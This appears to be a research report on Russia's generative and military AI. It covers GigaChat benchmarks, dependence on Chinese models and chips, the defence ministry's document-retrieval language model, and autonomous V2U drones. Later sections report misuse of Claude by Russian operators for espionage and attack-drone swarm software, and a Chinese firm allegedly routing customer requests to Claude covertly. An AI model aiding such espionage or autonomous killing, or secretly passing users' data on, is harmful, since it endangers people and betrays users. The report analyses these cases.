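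However, MERA is no longer a good measure of the gap. By ai-sage's own figures, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scores lower on it than its predecessor (67.3 against 71.2 out of 100), although it is much better at programming. DeepSeek's V3.2 also scores lower than an older version. It gets 61.7, while Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reports 67.7 for the older one.

Comparing a new Russian model with the older foreign model it matches is more informative. Sberbank launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). It averages 60.1 on ai-sage's 15 tests, and DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, averages 61.0, so the lag was about seven months. This is close to Vedyakhin's estimate, but it is the lag behind a Chinese open-weight model, and those models trail the best American ones. The developers also chose the tests, several of which are in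 Russian.

Despite the average, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was much weaker than DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests multi-step jobs at a computer's command line. It scored 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2. It did far better on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, scoring 42.6 to DeepSeek's 44.8. GigaChat 3.1 had scored 8.6 on that test.

Solntsev's figure of one month is hard to reconcile with these results. By July DeepSeek already had a V4 generation. ai-sage tested base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, on general knowledge and reasoning. GigaChat 3.5 only roughly matched V4 Flash, which is two-thirds its size.

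Sberbank presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 to address the weakness in multi-step work. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) gives its size as 708 billion parameters. According to *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (CNews, 2026), the model draws up a plan, uses tools, checks the result and corrects its mistakes, for several hours if necessary. The announcement also concedes that leading foreign models can already do this.

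A company press release, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), claims that GigaChat 4 can carry out more than a hundred steps in one task and handle a context of a million tokens, or 2,000–2,500 pages. In one demonstration, the model adapted a classic Mario game to run on a Mac, working from the cartridge file without the source code. That is impressive, but one demonstration doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Outsiders can test this because Sberbank has published the weights.

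### Efficient methods and Chinese help

Efficient design is one way to cope with the chip shortage, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is the best Russian example. It is about 40% smaller than its predecessor and uses 28 billion parameters per token instead of 36 billion. It needs about a quarter as much memory to keep track of each token in a long conversation. Its developers trained it with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much space as the usual 16-bit ones. ai-sage's sample command for running it uses eight accelerators, while the one for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra uses 16.

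These savings make a given level of quality cheaper but do little to close the gap, because a company with a hundred times as many chips can use the same published methods to train a much larger model. Sberbank returned to more than 700 billion parameters with GigaChat 4, so it apparently still sees an advantage in size.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for Bendett's argument. Export controls can stop a shipment of accelerators, but they can't stop someone in Russia from downloading a model that took months of computing to train in China. In Defense One, he wrote that it was unclear whether Beijing could replace the Western products that had left Russia. Chinese companies have since provided more software than he had reason to expect, mostly for free. By the 2024 CNAS report, he assumed that Russia would rely on China for AI technology.

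His doubts about hardware were better founded. Delta's most powerful server and the machines that ran GigaChat on MERA use Nvidia chips, not Chinese ones. So far, China has mattered more to Russia as a transit route for Western accelerators than as a maker of substitutes.

Russia therefore depends on China both for the weights beneath several of its main models and for the transit of most of its microelectronics. Sberbank trains its own models, so it depends on China only for the microelectronics, but tighter Chinese controls on re-exports would still hurt its next models. When Western suppliers left in 2022, Russia could turn to China. If China also restricted supply, Russia would have no comparable replacement, since India can re-export servers but has no open-weight model comparable to Qwen.

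## What the Russian military wants from generative AI

In May 2023, Bendett said that Russian military academics were "relatively mute" on generative AI in public. He thought their institutions were probably holding more up-to-date discussions in a classified setting, since they treat monitoring AI developments around the world as a top priority.

Part of this is almost certainly right, because Russian military writers summarise Western work on AI so often that someone at the MoD must have noticed ChatGPT within five months of its release. But the inference is hard to test, because the journals would contain nothing about such work whether it was secret or nonexistent. An internal paper or a contract from early 2023 would confirm the inference. If officials later said they had started from nothing well after that date, that would be evidence against it.

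The best evidence so far is a 24 November 2026 interview with Dmitry Shcherbinin, a deputy defence minister. Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people in the central military command bodies now have access to an LLM-based system. The ministry first experimented on an open network, then moved to a confidential one. The report does not date the experiments, so it shows that the ministry became interested in language models but not that it was already discussing them in the spring of 2023.

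### Three kinds of military AI

"Military AI" covers three quite different kinds of software.

| | What goes in | What comes out | Russian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text | Answers, summaries, drafts | The MoD's reference system |
| Decision support | Reports, maps, sensor data | A picture of the situation, forecasts, options | Svod, a network of digital services for the troops |
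| Image recognition and autonomy | Camera or radar images | A label, a position, a steering command | The V2U drone |

Decision-support software may include a language model or use no AI at all. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs that link drone operators to artillery. The operator marks a target on the screen, one program works out its coordinates, and the other calculates the gun's settings from stored firing tables. This has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes, but such calculations don't need a neural network.

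Russian announcements often blur these differences. RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026) reports Shcherbinin as saying that AI for battlefield decisions is partly in combat trials. Kommersant's own notice of the same interview more modestly describes it as AI for analysing the situation. Shcherbinin is quoted directly only as saying that the ministry is introducing "such systems", which doesn't indicate that he meant language models. He was more precise about Svod, which he explains in Kommersant's *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026) informs soldiers of all ranks about the situation around them and does not automate command. All six Russian force groupings were using Svod to some extent by September.

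### What the MoD said it wanted

In Bendett's 2023 account, defence ministry officials wanted AI mainly to analyse large amounts of data for commanders and to run uncrewed systems. They preferred "narrow" AI, built for one task. In July 2022, a discussion at ERA, the ministry's research campus, focused on machine vision, pattern recognition and processing large data sets.

According to Bendett, the ministry's concept for weapons with AI, from the same month, formally establishes human control over many aspects of their use. He compared the AI department of September 2022, which was to coordinate research and purchasing, to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and thought it might also set priorities and distribute money. He added that the military was learning from civilian developers to avoid repeating their work. In the 2024 CNAS report, he described the government as forcing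 the military and civilian sectors to cooperate more closely.

Russian military writers expect warfare to become "intellectualised" in the longer term, with AI taking over creative work that people now regard as their own. Humans would mainly watch the fighting, analyse the decisions of robotic systems and monitor the orders to attack. Official policy is to keep a human in the loop for now, but some of these writers look forward to the end of that policy.

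A general-purpose language model is the opposite of narrow AI, so it fits this programme awkwardly. But it is well suited to one thing MoD researchers wanted, which was turning unstructured data into usable knowledge. Much of the unstructured data in a headquarters is text. CSIS cites an analysis that found that drafting, presenting and approving documents takes up more than 55% of the time commanders spend planning and running operations. A model that shortened this work would be useful long before anyone trusted it to plan an attack.

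### Manuals and unorthodox decisions

Some MoD researchers doubted that AI could match a commander's judgment at all. Their argument, as Bendett reports it, runs as follows:

1. A military network learns from a sample limited by what experts know and what official documents and manuals contain.
2. Its solutions do not go beyond that sample.
3. In a crisis, people sometimes find creative and very risky solutions that the sample leaves out.
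4. The network will therefore miss them, however fast and precise its calculations are.

The researchers added that a person learns from a lifetime of conditions and events, and that this experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

The first step is false for today's language models. Even the small open GigaChat model was trained on far more text than an officer could read in a lifetime. That much text is bound to include accounts of feints and gambles as well as regulations.

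The second step is false as a general rule. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and found strategies that surprised strong players. Developers now also train language models partly by trial and error. In programming, for example, a computer can test an answer and reward it if it works, even if no human ever wrote anything similar.

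The argument holds up only as a practical point. An officer can quickly get ten unorthodox plans from a language model but has no easy way to find out which are brilliant and which are reckless. A game of chess has a clear result and a program either runs or fails, but nobody can fight the same battle a million times. A simulation can stand in for the battle, but its results for a surprise attack depend on assumptions that its designers took from the same experts and manuals.

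### Language models reach the ministry

In 2026, CSIS found that language processing in the Russian military still lagged far behind image recognition. It compared the two using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for basic research to 9 for equipment proven in operation. Russian specialists put computer vision at levels 6 to 9 and language processing at only 1 to 3. CSIS attributed this to the difficulty of designing networks that can interpret Russian military texts and to the armed forces' lack of certified text tools in operation.

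The first reason is less convincing than the second. Russian civilian models already handled ordinary Russian well in 2025, so the remaining difficulty is probably military jargon and secret documents that outside developers cannot use for training. A ministry can avoid much of this difficulty by running a finished model on its own network and giving it the documents there.

The MoD has now begun to do so. Its system works with restricted documents and connects to Garant and Konsultant, two Russian legal databases. It finds passages in laws and regulations, summarises them and drafts short notes. The ministry is also building a store of its own documents for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program looks for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. The ministry can update the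 store without retraining the model, and an officer can compare the answer with the original passage. The model can still misread a passage, and the search can miss the right one.

According to Kommersant, the next documents to be added are orders from the minister and his deputies, along with directives and manuals. This material closely resembles the limited sample that the MoD researchers complained about, but a user looking up regulations wants answers that stay close to the official text.

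*Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) adds that a separate platform for AI agents has more than 1,400 users. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Those available to the ministry can draft regulatory documents and make presentations.

These figures come from the ministry and count people with access, who may seldom use it. The 2,000 people are spread across more than 35 central bodies, an average of fewer than 60 in each. Even so, CSIS's description of language processing as early research is out of date, at least for office work.

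None of these accounts shows that GigaChat or YandexGPT is in service with the MoD. Kommersant and Khomyakov do not name the model behind either system, and CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the ministry and the large Russian technology companies. The ministry could still be running GigaChat, since Sberbank has published the weights of several versions and using them would not require a contract that outsiders might find.

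The Russian military could equally use a foreign open-weight model. CSIS's summary says that Russian developers are adapting Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use on closed local networks, but its section on text analysis describes most of this as likely in the future. That section relies partly on civilian job advertisements, which show large companies using GigaChat or YandexGPT and start-ups preferring open-weight models. The summary's list also includes YOLO, which recognises objects in images, so it is not a list of military chatbots.

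### Drones are further ahead

The most advanced Russian military AI is in drones. Bondar (2026) argues in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the V2U is autonomous, based on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones. The drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but had enough computing power to recognise objects and choose between them. Some also flew in groups and appeared to use visual markings to coordinate.

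Kontur disagrees, reporting in October 2026 that no fully autonomous Russian drones were known and listing the V2U among those with elements of autonomy, such as target recognition. The two may partly be using different definitions. A drone without a radio link cannot take orders in flight, but someone may still have chosen the area and the type of target before launch. Bondar's physical evidence makes it hard to believe that a human approved each final target.

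These drones depend on foreign parts as much as Russian chatbots do. Bondar identified 705 components relevant to AI in recovered Russian systems, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States. Those companies supplied about 69% of the memory and 57% of the processors, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics. Export controls are a smaller obstacle for drones than for large language models, because a drone needs one small computer and a large language model needs a server full of scarce accelerators.

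### What influence operators say about Russian chatbots

The academics may have been silent, but people who spread pro-Russian messages online have discussed generative AI at length. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the online communications of pro-Russian hackers and influencers, and of people linked to the Wagner mercenary group. They share practical advice, criticise one another's methods and recruit people with technical skills. Many see AI as a cheap way to produce and spread persuasive material, but they also fear that Western dominance of the technology will turn Russian public opinion against the state.

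*Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, a 2025 RUSI commentary by Antonio Giustozzi, describes users who complained that GigaChat and YandexGPT were less responsive than Western tools and gave worse answers. Some answers were also politically awkward, such as a refusal to recognise the annexation of Crimea and Donbas. Giustozzi blames underlying foreign technology such as GPT and the image generator Midjourney. That explanation is doubtful for GigaChat, whose developers trained their own model, and a cautious filter could produce the same refusal.

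The complaints show what some users thought in 2025, before the newest Russian models appeared. They reveal little about the MoD, and the larger RUSI study does not assess planning by senior intelligence officials. Giustozzi also doubts that better tools would be enough. Wagner's influence campaigns in Africa succeeded largely because they worked with local media and influencers, and Russia has few such partners in Europe.

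### Russians using American models

Some Russians doing military work use an American model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026 by the American company Anthropic, describes abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involves a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The operator used AI throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology.

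Two other Russian cases concern software for weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says they include freelancers working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models are much better at such engineering than they were a year ago. The freelancers therefore had a practical reason to choose a leading foreign model, especially as GigaChat was still weak at multi-step work for much of this period.

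The report also accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude. According to The Next Web, one of these requests contained working login details for a Russian defence agency. Someone at the agency may have pasted them into what looked like a Chinese chatbot, but a hacker who had stolen them could equally have done so.

Anthropic can only observe people who use its own products. Its cases show that some Russians prefer Claude for this work, but not how many others use Qwen or GigaChat on a private server. They also do not show that the MoD has decided to rely on American models, which would let a foreign company see the ministry's requests and close its accounts.

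### Would falling behind make Russia take more risks?

In the CNAS report, Bendett warns that Russia's weakness could make its AI more dangerous. The war has exposed the failings of its armed forces, so the Kremlin wants AI to strengthen its asymmetric tools, which are ways to hurt a stronger opponent without matching its power. The further behind Russia believes it is in technology, the more vulnerable it may feel, and the more risk it may accept in deploying AI to keep up.

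A country that trails in AI may be less careful if it expects to lose a race in which everyone is careful. It can also wait for others to make mistakes and then copy what works, as Russia does to some extent when it adapts foreign open-weight models.

Official statements suggest caution. The 2022 concept requires human control, and MoD officials say the commander always makes the final decision. In Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy says that using AI does not relieve people, commanders or the state of responsibility under the laws of war. However, a commander can be responsible for a strike without being able to control it, for example when nobody can call back the drone.

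Russia has also resisted making human control a legal requirement. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Lenta.ru, Russia and the United States effectively blocked a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and had several provisions on human control removed from the text. The American role fits poorly with Bendett's explanation, since the United States leads in AI and took the same position.

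The V2U is stronger evidence that the doctrine does not constrain Russia in practice. Bondar finds that Russia has kept developing and deploying it despite civilian casualties. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says the drone in the July strike on Zaporizhzhia had no connection to its operator. Both accounts fit Bendett's prediction that Russia would accept more risk, but they do not establish that it did so because it felt technologically inferior, as he argued. Ukrainian jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, which would give any army a motive to remove the human. Shcherbinin's justification is closer to Bendett's. He told Kommersant that NATO countries and both sides in the war already use AI in combat, and that Russia is working on it too.

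The MoD has so far been more careful with language models. It began with legal searches on a closed network, where an error is more likely to result in a flawed memo than in deaths. The risk would grow if the nuclear forces used such a model. Sokolov reports that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 provides for AI in these forces, as well as in air defence and electronic warfare, and Bendett expects it to help human operators analyse data there. Neither describes a language model in that role. If a language model summarised warnings of an attack, a human could still make the final decision, but might not have time to check the summary with only minutes to act. Bendett raised the same difficulty in 2023, when he wrote that faster warfare might affect an operator's ability to decide correctly.
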